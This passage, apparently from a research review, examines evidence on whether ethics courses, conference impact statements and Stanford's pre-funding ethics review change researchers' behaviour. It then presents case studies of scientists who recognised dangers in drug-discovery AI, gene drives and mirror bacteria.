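Evaluators also often write tests to match their own courses. The Defining Issues Test is an older, general measure that scores how far people put principles ahead of self-interest and convention when they weigh several moral dilemmas. None of the studies in the 2022 analysis that used it found a significant effect, even where students had improved a lot on other measures. One study omitted the statistics for this test because it had found no effect, so the analysts could not include the result and the average for judgment came out too high. A general test may not be sensitive enough to detect what a course on research teaches. But if students improve only on questions that resemble their lessons, they may not recognise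 a problem that looks different.

Studies with disappointing results may also go unpublished. The results of small studies should scatter evenly around the true effect, so a shortage of weak results suggests that some are missing. From this, Katsarov and colleagues estimated that three studies of judgment were missing and that including them would lower the average effect from 0.41 to 0.33. They found no such gap for the other outcomes, and unpublished studies had almost the same average effect (0.50) as published ones (0.55).

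The 2009 meta-analysis found that courses tended to do better when the people who wrote the evaluation had also taught the course. These instructors may have been unusually good teachers, or they may have taught what they knew would be on the test. Either way, the average evaluated course may be better than the average course.

Antes, Wang and colleagues (2010) studied research ethics courses that universities were already running. They contacted more than 200 instructors at 21 American research universities and medical schools. Forty instructors enrolled their courses, and 173 participants completed a test of ethical decisions. Overall, the training did not make participants' decisions more ethical, and it made their decisions about the business side of research, such as bidding for contracts, worse. Participants paid more attention to their own motives but were less inclined to seek help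 or consider other people's perspectives. They also became more willing to endorse deception, retaliation and avoiding responsibility.

Instructors probably volunteer courses they think are good, so volunteering is unlikely to explain the bad results. The study is small and its data come from 2005 to 2007, so it doesn't show that today's courses do harm. But it raises the possibility, which Antes and colleagues discuss, that training makes people overconfident about handling ethical problems. After a course on research hazards, an overconfident scientist might stop consulting the safety officer.

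### Attitudes years later

Most evaluators test students at the end of an ethics course and don't follow up later. *Effectiveness of medical ethics education* (Moreira, Teixeira and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 26 evaluations of ethics teaching for medical students and doctors. Only eight included a later follow-up, and only one of those also had a control group and tests before and after the course.

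The sociologist Erin Cech followed students for much longer, though she studied whole engineering degrees rather than a single course. *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014) draws on repeated surveys of more than 300 students at four American colleges, from their first year until about 18 months after they graduated. The surveys asked students how important they considered their professional and ethical responsibilities, the consequences of technology, how people use machines, and social consciousness.

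Students' concern for public welfare declined during their engineering education. It was higher among those who saw their programmes as emphasising ethical and social issues, which fits the idea that people take their cue from what those around them value. But students who already cared about such issues may have noticed that emphasis more, or chosen programmes that had it. The decline could partly reflect growing older, since students in other subjects may also become less idealistic between 18 and 24. Even so, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes one ethics course will be enough, because a ten-hour course has to compete with everything else students learn over about four years about what matters in their profession.

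Cech's questions were about priorities, so the answers do not show whether students' estimates of danger became more accurate or less.

### Recorded conduct

There is even less evidence about conduct. *Reliability and validation of an attitude scale regarding responsible conduct in research*, a study of researchers in the Arab region, says earlier research found mixed results on whether ethics education reduces misconduct. Misconduct is hard to study because people hide it and because those who have had training may be more willing to admit it, as former students of the Virginia Tech engineering ethics course perhaps were.

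Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, looked for studies that measured what students did instead of asking them about it. He found two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of donations to student charities that he could reanalyse. Together they suggested that ethics classes had no overall effect, but he thought the research was too limited to support a conclusion.

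Eric Schwitzgebel then ran an experiment with two other philosophers, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, at the University of California, Riverside. They chose the ethics of eating meat because students' opinions on it vary and are easily changed, and because the university's dining records would show what students bought. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or, as a control, the ethics of giving to charity. Both groups read an article, could watch a short video and attended one 50-minute discussion.

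The researchers then examined 13,642 anonymised campus restaurant receipts, which covered 495 of the students before and after the class. Scientific American reports that the students did not know about this, so they had no reason to avoid meat to please their teachers. Among purchases of at least $4.99, roughly the price of a meal, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had studied meat and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Among all purchases, the share in the meat group fell from 28% to 25%, according to Schwitzgebel's blog post *Yep, It Replicates!* (2021). In a later questionnaire, 43% of the meat group and 29% of the charity group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical.

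The same team repeated the experiment in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023). They had 730 students in three large classes read an argument for vegetarianism and discuss it in small groups. Half of the students also watched a campaign video with footage from factory farms. Students again bought less meat afterwards. This makes a chance result much less likely, but it is still unclear how much of the effect came from the argument and how much from the discussion or the footage.

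The original experiment tracked purchases only for the rest of the term. Andrew Jalil and colleagues ran a separate, longer trial of a single talk about the effects of meat on health and the climate. In a follow-up published in 2023, they found that students who heard the talk had reduced the share of their meals containing meat by 5.6 percentage points, and that the effect had not faded after three years. Under some conditions, then, one class can change behavior for years.

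Those conditions made it easier to change behaviour. A student who is persuaded can choose the bean burrito at the next meal without harming their career or asking anyone's permission. They also make the choice several times a week, so a new habit can form. A biologist who is persuaded that an experiment is too dangerous may have to give up a grant, disappoint a supervisor and explain a gap in their publications. Such decisions are also rare, so the biologist may have forgotten the class by the time one comes up.

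### Ethics modules in computer science courses

Computer science departments increasingly teach ethics within their technical courses. In Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme, for example, philosophers teach sessions in computer science courses on ethical problems related to the technical material. Students who would never choose a separate ethics class therefore still receive some ethics teaching.

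In *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2023), Matthew Kopec and colleagues evaluated modules of this kind at Northeastern University and found a positive effect on students' moral attitudes. Students also felt better prepared afterward for the ethical problems they would meet in their careers. At the University of Toronto, Diane Horton and colleagues likewise reported that students became more interested in ethics and more confident in dealing with it.

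Students' interest is valuable, especially in a field where some researchers think policy is someone else's job. Their confidence is harder to interpret, because students who feel better prepared may actually be better prepared, or they may have developed the overconfidence that Antes and colleagues worried about. Telling which is true would require a test of skill, such as giving students the design of an unfamiliar system and counting how many of its likely harms they identify.

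A field study of ethics teaching in other sciences compared modules embedded in existing courses with separate courses. Both made students more confident in acting ethically, more courageous and better at seeing other people's perspectives, but neither affected their moral judgment or their knowledge of responsible research. Evaluators who measure only confidence and attitudes could therefore report success while students' judgment stays the same. The researchers had expected separate courses to work better, and the 2009 meta-analysis had favoured separate seminars, but separate courses were no better than embedded modules. So departments have little reason to reject modules merely because they are embedded.

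### Ethical reasoning and estimates of danger

None of these evaluations reports how participants judged the danger of their own research. The five outcomes in the 2022 meta-analysis do not include an estimate of how likely or how bad a harm would be. Cech measured what students considered important, and Schwitzgebel and colleagues measured moral opinions and lunch choices.

Sensitivity, the ability to notice an ethical problem, is the outcome closest to awareness of a hazard. Judgment is less like risk judgment than it sounds, because it is scored on the kind of reason a person gives. People score well for citing principles such as preventing harm or respecting autonomy, and badly for citing self-interest or convention. A student could therefore get a high mark for wanting to halt a harmless experiment to prevent a catastrophe, and a low mark for correctly calling it safe because it followed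 the standard rules.

Research ethics courses also have an easier task, because most of the answers are not in dispute. Nearly every scientist agrees that inventing data is wrong, so teachers can concentrate on helping people recognise and resist the temptation. But scientists disagree about how dangerous altered flu viruses are, so a teacher has no agreed answer to teach. The effect sizes for ethics training therefore can't be used to predict how much a course would improve scientists' risk judgments.

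The findings about teaching methods are more likely to carry over. Asking scientists to decide what they would do about a hazard in their own field, with a deadline approaching and a supervisor waiting for results, looks more promising than a general discussion of responsibility. Some of the course content is also relevant. The 2017 meta-analysis found the strongest effects for courses that taught people to forecast outcomes, analyse consequences and examine their emotions, and the 2009 results also favoured teaching about common errors in reasoning. Scientists need all of these to estimate a danger, although the evaluators scored how ethical people's decisions were, not how accurate their forecasts were.

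Emotional engagement could also mislead students, however, because a vivid role play about an escaped virus could trigger the affect heuristic and turn them against safe virus research as well. Evaluators could detect this by including both a hazardous project and a harmless one among the test cases. Students who had learned to judge danger would become more concerned only about the hazardous project.

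## Impact statements and ethics review in computer science

Because researchers may forget an ethics course before they need it, some computer scientists have tried requiring them to consider possible harms before they can publish or receive funding. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the leading AI conferences, began requiring authors to describe how their research might affect society. That year, Stanford University began withholding some AI grants until applicants had discussed the risks with a panel.

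### Why researchers do not look ahead

*That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 computer scientists, nine of them working mainly in AI, at ten North American institutions. All 20 said that researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their inventions, but none did so proactively, though 18 could recall an unintended consequence of their own research. Ten said they did not spend enough time thinking about unintended consequences, and four said they spent none.

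Many researchers thought their own work was unlikely to do harm. Some said this was because they meant well, and others because their work was too obscure or at too early a stage to be misused. One language researcher said that anyone who wanted to produce fake news on a large scale would probably have picked a different model. None could say at what stage their research would become risky enough to examine.

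Others thought somebody else was checking. Several relied on institutional review boards (IRBs), the university committees that protect study participants, although American rules bar these boards from considering effects on society at large. Some senior researchers assumed ethics courses had prepared their students, while students assumed their supervisors would spot any problem.

Events influenced these researchers more than principles did. Thirteen said that an unintended consequence had affected their later decisions, and three of them had dropped a project or an idea. One changed research topic after reading Reddit comments about a video of the project. With only 20 interviews, the counts are weak evidence about the whole field. People may also have called the subject important because they thought the interviewers expected it, though that would not explain why they admitted to doing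 so little about it.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

The 2020 statement had to cover positive and negative outcomes and did not count towards the page limit. Researchers with very theoretical papers could write that it did not apply. The organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, although they might reject one on ethical grounds.

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. About 10% of all papers effectively opted out, as did 25% of theory papers. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use.

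Ashurst and colleagues searched impact statements for synonyms of "positive" and "negative". They found at least one positive word in 90% of statements and at least one negative word in 80%. Nobody has counted how many statements named a specific harm, but the share is probably below 80%, because a statement can contain a negative word without naming a specific harm.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos sorted the contents of 300 broader impact statements into themes in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). About 24% of the statements discussed bias or fairness, 19% privacy, 10% the environment and 6% jobs. The most common theme was efficiency (30%), which authors often treated as a benefit without saying whom it would help.

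Some statements were specific. One team that had built a tool for planning health visits warned that it might encourage clinics to replace community health workers with automated calls. In other statements, researchers named only a broad field of application, or conceded at the end that any method of this kind could have military uses. About 64% of statements mentioned who might be affected, though sometimes only by naming a field such as healthcare. Only 10% mentioned when the effects might occur, and these were rarely more precise than "immediate" or "long-term".

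Misuse came up regularly, but Nanayakkara and colleagues did not count how often. The word "malicious" appears 113 times in the full set, so at most 6% of statements used it, though authors can describe misuse in other words. Nanayakkara and colleagues did not list catastrophe as a theme. The least common type of impact they listed appeared in 17 of 300 statements, so catastrophic risk was probably rarer than that. Researchers wrote these statements more than two years before ChatGPT and might write different ones today.

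One recurring argument was that a paper only slightly improves on existing methods and so adds little danger. This can be true of every paper and still mislead the field, because a hundred small improvements can add up to a dangerous capability that no author feels responsible for.

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to the conference. According to Ashurst and colleagues, the vast majority spent less than two hours on their impact statement, just under half spent less than one hour, and 16% asked someone outside the team for help. Many were nonchalant about the requirement or found it a burden, and they wanted examples to follow. Some who supported the requirement said that thinking the question through had been the most valuable part.

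In 2021 the organisers dropped the separate section, saying that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. They replaced it with a checklist that asks, among other things, whether the paper discusses potential negative impacts on society. This discussion now counted towards the page limit. Authors got an extra page, but they could use it for other content.

### Review before funding at Stanford

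The Stanford scheme, called the Ethics and Society Review, grew out of a rejected grant application. In Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein recalls a colleague's email pointing out that IRBs look at risks to research participants and not at risks to society. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how the review works:

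1. Applicants attach a statement to their grant proposal. It describes the risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and how the design of the project will reduce them.
2. The funding programme judges the proposals on merit and forwards those it wants to fund.
3. At least two panel members read each proposal, one who knows the field and one with a different background. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5.
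4. The panel, which includes philosophers, doctors and computer scientists, meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. It clears some and asks the other applicants to respond.
5. Those applicants exchange replies with the panel, or meet its chairs, until they agree on a plan.
6. The panel sends its recommendation to the funder, which makes the final decision and releases the money.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller "seed" grants. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the seed projects, and eventually supported every proposal. One large project was an AI tutor for schools. The panel asked whose data the tutor would learn from, whether schools would use it to replace teachers, and whether it would neglect the students most likely to drop out. The researchers committed to designing the tutor on the assumption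 that a teacher would be in the room.

Bernstein and colleagues counted the concerns in the 35 small proposals. The panel's column covers issues that the applicants had left out.

| Concern | Raised by applicants | Added by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Data or users that do not represent everyone | 18 | 6 |
| Protection of research participants (a matter for IRBs) | 14 | 6 |
| Too few perspectives in the design | 13 | 8 |
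| Dual use | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society as a whole | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

The panel found something new in 26 of the 35 proposals. In eight of them it pointed out a possible misuse that the applicants had not mentioned, which suggests that researchers who are asked to look for misuse still miss much of it.

In a survey afterwards, 58% of researchers said the review had influenced the design of their project. The figure was 67% among those the panel had asked to respond, but that group was only a handful of people. The survey covered only the small grants, and researchers from 12 of those 35 projects did not reply. If the review influenced none of those 12 projects, the overall share would be about 38%.

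Interviews with 16 of the researchers suggested a smaller effect. Four could name a concrete change, and one of them had reorganised a whole project around privacy. Six expected the review to affect work that had hardly begun, and the other six reported no change. The evaluation had no comparison group and no measurement beforehand, and a few people had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. The team that runs the scheme also carried out the evaluation, although outsiders conducted the interviews.

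The only later figures come from the same team. In a letter to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), Stanford HAI (2024) reported that the review had covered more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers. Deliberate misuse came up in 61% of projects, compared with at most 51% of the small proposals in the first year. AI research may have become easier to misuse, but the instructions now include a list of common concerns, which would prompt more applicants to mention misuse even if the projects had not changed.

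One team described in the letter was building software to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. An example in the instructions helped the researchers realise that someone could use the software to design poisons. They first proposed publicising its proper uses and monitoring its users. The panel wanted stronger measures, so the researchers consulted officials, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and came back for more help. David Magnus, one of the review's founders, told Stanford HAI that requests like theirs led Stanford to develop a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. This is good evidence that a review can start a serious effort to prevent misuse, though the letter does not measure how often that happens.

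### What can still change

By the time researchers submit a paper, they have chosen the problem, collected the data and run most of the experiments. They can still change the wording, add a test or limit who gets the software. Before a project is funded, they can also change the question, the data or the partners, or drop the idea. One of the Stanford researchers said the panel's comments might have changed the project if the team had not already had the data.

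Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, measured how much authors change their papers at the later stage. They studied ICLR, another leading AI conference, where reviewers can flag a paper for ethical concerns. Reviewers flagged 2,498 submissions between 2022 and 2026, and 1,857 of them were rejected or withdrawn. Nishi and colleagues found later public versions of 446 of those 1,857 and compared them with the originals.

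| What the authors changed in response to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly how they described the work | 153 | 34% |
| Methods or procedures | 76 | 17% |

The changes to methods and procedures included removing details that identified people, obtaining consent and adding safety tests. The 17% is only a rough measure of what flags achieve. Some authors might have made the same changes without a flag. The sample also omits flagged papers that the conference accepted, and any projects that authors may have abandoned because of a flag. Some flags must also have been mistaken, and changing nothing was the right response to those.

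The gap between this 17% and Stanford's 58% doesn't show that early review works three times as well, because Nishi and colleagues inspected the papers, while Bernstein and colleagues asked people about their own projects. A closer match is the four out of 16 Stanford interviewees (25%) who could name a concrete change, but with so few people, the difference from 17% could easily be due to chance. Some of Stanford's successes also might not have counted as changes at ICLR. For example, one team developing a workplace stress sensor satisfied the panel partly by promising to explain the importance of its privacy features in future papers, which Nishi and colleagues would probably have classed as a change of description.

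Early review also has a drawback, because reviewers know less about what the project will produce. One researcher told Do and colleagues that it was extremely difficult to predict what could go wrong before seeing a system in use. The case for reviewing before funding is therefore strongest when the harm follows from a project's aim, as with a tool for designing toxic chemicals, and weaker when it depends on an unexpected result.

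### Conduct, belief and box-ticking

A requirement can change what people do without persuading them. Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Three of the 25 authors agreed to an interview. One called peer review "an editorial process" and another compared it to a coin flip.

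Stanford also has less leverage over researchers once it has released the money. In 2021 Bernstein and colleagues were arranging for grant holders to report every year on their commitments, but the 2024 letter includes no figures on how many grant holders kept them.

Having to go through review can make researchers more aware of the risks of their work, partly because they worry about what colleagues will think. One engineer said the team spent two hours inventing bad uses for its own technology to avoid being embarrassed in front of the panel. Eight of the 16 interviewees said the process had raised issues that were new to them.

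The review is less suited to improving estimates of danger. Many early applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. The organisers thought this was a misunderstanding and began to require a plan for reducing the risk instead. That probably improves projects, but some risks really are unlikely. The panel also did not show applicants its 1-to-5 ratings, and some complained that they could not tell how serious it thought a problem was. The organisers could ask applicants to rate their own projects before and after seeing the panel's rating and reasons. This would show whether applicants' ratings move closer to the panel's, though not whose ratings were right.

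The opposite worry is that requiring researchers to write about ethics turns it into a formality. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (2019) that getting ethics approval has already become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers. People interviewed by Do and colleagues described impact statements similarly, and one Stanford researcher thought the last round of replies was "busy work". Many NeurIPS authors also copied the conference's suggested sentence about having no foreseeable consequences, or followed the bullet points in its template.

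Routine cannot be the main cause of thin statements at NeurIPS, however, because they were already thin in the first year, before anyone could have tired of writing them. Weak incentives are a better explanation, since authors had little to gain from writing a careful statement or to lose from writing a careless one. Even so, 75% of theory papers included some discussion of impact when their authors could have opted out with a sentence. Stanford now has several years of statements, and comparing the same researchers' early and recent ones would be a better test of whether repetition makes people careless.

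### Requirements in 2025 and 2026

NeurIPS's *2025 FAQ for Authors* (2025) confirms that papers do not need a broader impacts section. Authors complete the checklist, and the conference's code of ethics, set out in NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* for 2026, covers effects on society and the environment. The main language processing conferences use a checklist based largely on the NeurIPS one. Since 2025 they have published the completed checklist with each accepted paper, so readers can see authors' answers. ACL Rolling Review announced this change in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

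*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), a study of computer security conferences, reports that some researchers, especially junior ones, said they had received no feedback on the ethical considerations they had written. Nishi and colleagues propose requiring authors to disclose earlier ethics flags confidentially when they resubmit a paper. They also suggest an ethics review before the full paper, while authors can still change the experiments.

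Funders are better placed to act early, but they have tended to ask about benefits. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, noted that applicants had little incentive to mention possible harms because funders' criteria emphasised public benefit. By contrast, applicants to the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme filled in an ethics checklist, and independent experts then screened many of the proposals before funding, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*.

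In 2024 the NSF asked for advice on how to consider ethical and safety risks in its own reviews. Applicants already had to describe how their work could benefit society, and the Stanford team recommended asking them about harm as well. The team also suggested adding one or two reviewers to existing panels, which might take less time than setting up a separate process.

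## Scientists who found the danger in their own projects

Like the Stanford team with the toxicity software, a small American drug company found that someone could use its software to design poisons. The company looked into this only because conference organizers had asked it to. Biologists working on gene drives and mirror life also came to fear technologies they had wanted to build. No regulator made any of these scientists change course, so their accounts may help show what persuades people who know a technology well.

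### Software that designed poisons

In 2020 Spiez Convergence, a Swiss conference on scientific trends that could threaten security, invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to speak about how drug-discovery AI might be misused. The company looks for drugs against rare and infectious diseases. Sean Ekins, its chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, tested whether their own molecule-designing software could produce poisons. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The candidates included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and new molecules that the company's models predicted would be more toxic than VX.

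The results made both men uncomfortable. They wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line just by running the software, and decided not to narrow down the list or test any of the molecules.

*Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides by Ekins, reproduces the explanation he and his colleagues published in 2022: "The thought had never previously struck us." They worked on computers and associated misuse with people who handled germs or toxic chemicals. They had also spent decades using software to keep toxic features out of drugs. Even their projects on Ebola and neurotoxins had not made them think of misuse. They had the technical knowledge to see the danger, but nobody had asked them to look for it.

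The exercise changed what they did. They briefed the White House, and Ekins lists ten briefings, talks and invitations between March and October 2022, as well as a phone call from the FBI. They proposed limiting access to such software and training company scientists to spot possible misuse, and they said they would restrict any models they released themselves. The slides show that Ekins was still speaking about the subject in 2024 or later. By then he was also asking whether they should have done the exercise at all, and recommending that researchers weigh benefits and risks before starting such work.

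This was an easy change to keep up. The company could go on designing drugs, and the publicity brought it offers of collaboration.

It is harder to say whether the scientists' risk judgments became more accurate. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence specialist at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past weapons programmes, things that were possible in theory had repeatedly proved impossible in practice. In the subtitle of a response in *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) complains of an "unreasonable spectre" of AI inventing chemical weapons, "as if we didn't already have enough of them".

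A calculation shows the force of that remark. Suppose an attacker without AI has a 90% chance of identifying a suitable poison, because some are already well known, and a 1% chance of managing everything else. The overall chance of success is

0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9%

Software that made the first step certain would raise this to only 1%. The software would matter far more if it also helped with the harder steps. The company's exercise tested only the first step, so it was better evidence that the company's scientists had overlooked a danger than that the danger was large.

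### Gene drives that spread by themselves

An animal normally passes each of its two copies of a gene to half its offspring. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that is passed to more than half. The best-known kind uses CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. The drive cuts the matching chromosome inherited from the other parent, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into that chromosome.

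Suppose that 1% of the gene copies in a population carry a perfect drive, one that always copies itself and does the animals no harm. A gene copy in the next generation escapes only if neither parent passed on the drive, so the share without it is squared in every generation. After eight generations the share with the drive is

1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 92%

An ordinary gene that gave no advantage would stay at about 1%. With a gene drive, someone who released a few animals could change a whole species, which makes the drive useful against malaria mosquitoes and dangerous if it spreads to the wrong place.

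Kevin Esvelt, a biologist now at MIT, pioneered the use of CRISPR for gene drives in 2013 and at first promoted them for conservation. In 2016 New Zealand announced a plan to eliminate all its rats, possums and stoats by 2050, and it was reportedly considering using gene drives. Esvelt and Gemmell (2017), in *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, warned that self-spreading versions could escape. Possums, for example, are pests in New Zealand but native to Australia, so a few possums carrying the gene drive across the sea could threaten the species where people want to protect it.

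Other scientists had taken some reassurance from the fact that animals can become resistant to a gene drive. A cell sometimes repairs the drive's cut in a way that changes the target, so the drive no longer recognises it. If the drive is harmful, animals with the changed target have an advantage over those it would weaken. In *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018) used mathematical models based on existing experiments to test whether resistance would keep a drive from spreading. They found that resistance would stop a drive from reaching every animal in a large population, but that even the least effective drives reported by then would probably invade wild populations.

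The result showed that a gene drive could fail to rid New Zealand of possums, because resistant animals would survive, and still spread through much of Australia. A drive that worked poorly in the laboratory was therefore not necessarily safe.

Esvelt was one of the modellers, so he probably knew the result before it appeared in June 2018. But the result can't explain all his caution. He had opposed commercial use almost from the start, at least until safeguards were in place. In 2016 he publicly questioned whether anyone had the right to run an experiment that could affect the whole world if it went wrong. The model gave him a specific reason to apply this general worry to conservation.

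He recommended drives designed to stay local. One kind depends on extra genetic parts that animals inherit in the ordinary way. Each time carriers breed with wild animals, their young receive fewer of these parts, and eventually the drive stops. *Novel combination of CRISPR-based gene drives eliminates resistance and localises spread*, a 2021 modelling study, simulated such a design in Britain's invasive grey squirrels. In the model, the drive controlled the targeted squirrels with little risk to other populations, and managers could limit its reach by adjusting how many modified animals they released. *Towards the genetic control of invasive species* describes other designs that spread only once they are common in a population, so a few escaped animals would not be enough to spread the drive.

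Esvelt did not persuade everyone to give up self-spreading drives. In *Principles for gene drive research*, Emerson, James and colleagues (2017) set out rules under which sponsors, including the Gates Foundation, would continue to support gene drive research. They pointed out that malaria had caused about 212 million infections in 2015 and was killing someone every minute. A sponsor could accept the model in full and still support a drive against malaria mosquitoes, because wide spread may be the purpose of such a drive. In 2022, Hay and Guo were still discussing the use of drives to eliminate invasive species in *Gene drive-mediated population elimination for biodiversity conservation*.

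### The plan to build mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. Mirror life would use the opposite forms. It does not exist, but Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by the research organisation RAND, that it could be created in 10 to 30 years.

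In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists spent four days choosing ambitious ideas for the NSF to fund, and mirror bacteria became a leading candidate. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) quotes John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, as saying that everybody there thought the idea was "cool". The body's enzymes struggle to break down mirror molecules, so these molecules could serve as long-lasting drugs, and mirror bacteria might manufacture them. Building a mirror bacterium would also test how well biologists understood cells.

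The NSF then awarded a $3 million grant to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. The recipients included Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota. The word "safely" shows that they had thought about safety in some form.

They could have read much more specific warnings. In *Opening remarks* to a National Academies workshop, Smith (2025) quotes a 1992 letter in *Science*, which said that mirror life would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life and that anyone hoping to make it should consider this in detail first. The central argument had therefore been public for 27 years when the NSF group met, and *Wired* had made a similar point in 2010. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told Ornes that mirror microbes had once seemed too remote to take seriously.

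### How the researchers changed their minds

The challenge came from outside the field. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, had been compiling research on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, and someone on its biosecurity staff suggested looking at mirror life. In 2019 the foundation began paying Esvelt to study biosecurity, including mirror life. The more he read about immunology and how microbes compete, the more worried he became.

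Esvelt was not an expert in all of these subjects, so in February 2022 he presented his argument to Relman over dinner near Washington, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman couldn't find a mistake. He then consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists whom he knew well, and they could not reassure him either. He and Jack Szostak, a Nobel prize-winning chemist, brought together a larger group that included Adamala. From late 2023 the group asked experts to try to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence.

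At the meetings, chemists learned how far biologists had got towards building a cell from scratch, and biologists learned what large mirror molecules chemists could make. This gave both groups reason to think mirror life was more feasible than they had supposed. Neither group had known enough about immunity to judge what mirror life would do. Glass recalls that nobody at the 2019 meeting was an immunologist or infectious disease specialist.

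Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried when he first heard about mirror life in 2024. The immune system can make antibodies against almost any shape, so he saw no reason why a mirror image should be a problem. When he looked more closely, he realised that the trouble would start much earlier. Before the body makes antibodies, certain immune cells have to detect an invader, using receptors that are themselves left- or right-handed. If these receptors don't recognise a mirror bacterium, the body may never begin a full response.

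This argument is the most likely to have been decisive, though nobody appears to have asked the whole group which one moved them most. It removed the main reason for reassurance, and the synthetic biologists could not have supplied it themselves. Hand's account is also good evidence of learning, because he can name the belief he gave up and the fact that changed his mind.

The group had to answer other objections. Some nutrients have no handedness, so mirror bacteria would not necessarily starve for lack of food with the right handedness. Predators might eat them, but the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them. Even if laboratories made versions that cannot live outside the lab, someone else could later make versions without that safeguard.

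Glass at first thought the danger couldn't be real. As Relman and a scientist from Open Philanthropy took him through the arguments and counterarguments, he began to feel ill, because he saw that his twenty years of work might be helping to make a catastrophe possible. Adamala told Zadeh, in *The Doomsday Organism*, that her change of mind had been "very gradual". She has also said she was embarrassed not to have been the first to raise the risks.

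In December 2024 they and 36 others published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that most of them had been sceptical at first, but that they now thought mirror bacteria might cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that the organisms would be safe, that funders refuse to support such work, and that governments consider controls on a few of the technologies leading to it. A 299-page technical report gave the details.

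They did not propose restricting research on individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce, or most research on ordinary synthetic cells, so agreeing meant giving up much less. James Smith, who leads the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit set up to address the risk, told 80,000 Hours that the foreseeable benefits of mirror life were "really quite minor" and that he expected no strong commercial interest in it.

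### What the signers and the sceptics dispute

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, predicts that mirror bacteria would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" to natural ones, as quoted in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. The signers agree that mirror bacteria would find less food and grow more slowly, but reply that a population grows whenever its members multiply faster than they die.

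Imagine ordinary bacteria that double every day while predators and other causes kill half of them every day. Their number stays the same. Mirror bacteria that doubled only once every ten days, but had no losses at all, would double 36 times in a year, which multiplies the original number by

2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion

They would run short of food long before that. But if hunger, sunlight and competition killed more than about 7% of them a day, the population would die out. The disagreement is therefore about how quickly they would die without predators or immune systems killing them. No one has measured this, and measuring it directly would require making the organism. Other critics note that the immune system already recognises some natural sugar chains in both left- and right-handed forms. They propose testing its response to mirror molecules, a test that would be safe.

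Adamala and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out disaster, without estimating its probability. People with very different estimates can sign such a statement, as they did at Asilomar in 1975. Suppose that mirror bacteria would save 1,000 lives that other methods could not. A one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, so even someone who thought disaster that unlikely should oppose making the bacteria.

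The conclusion is weaker if the restrictions also stop other useful research. The hardest case is the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery cells use to make proteins. Adamala would draw the line there because she thinks the steps from a mirror ribosome to mirror life would be fairly simple. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, has spent a decade trying to build one. He told Ornes that it could make useful drugs more efficiently and that a living mirror organism is far beyond present science. Zhu has a stake in the answer, but he also knows the practical difficulties better than almost anyone.

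### Meetings and recommendations through 2026

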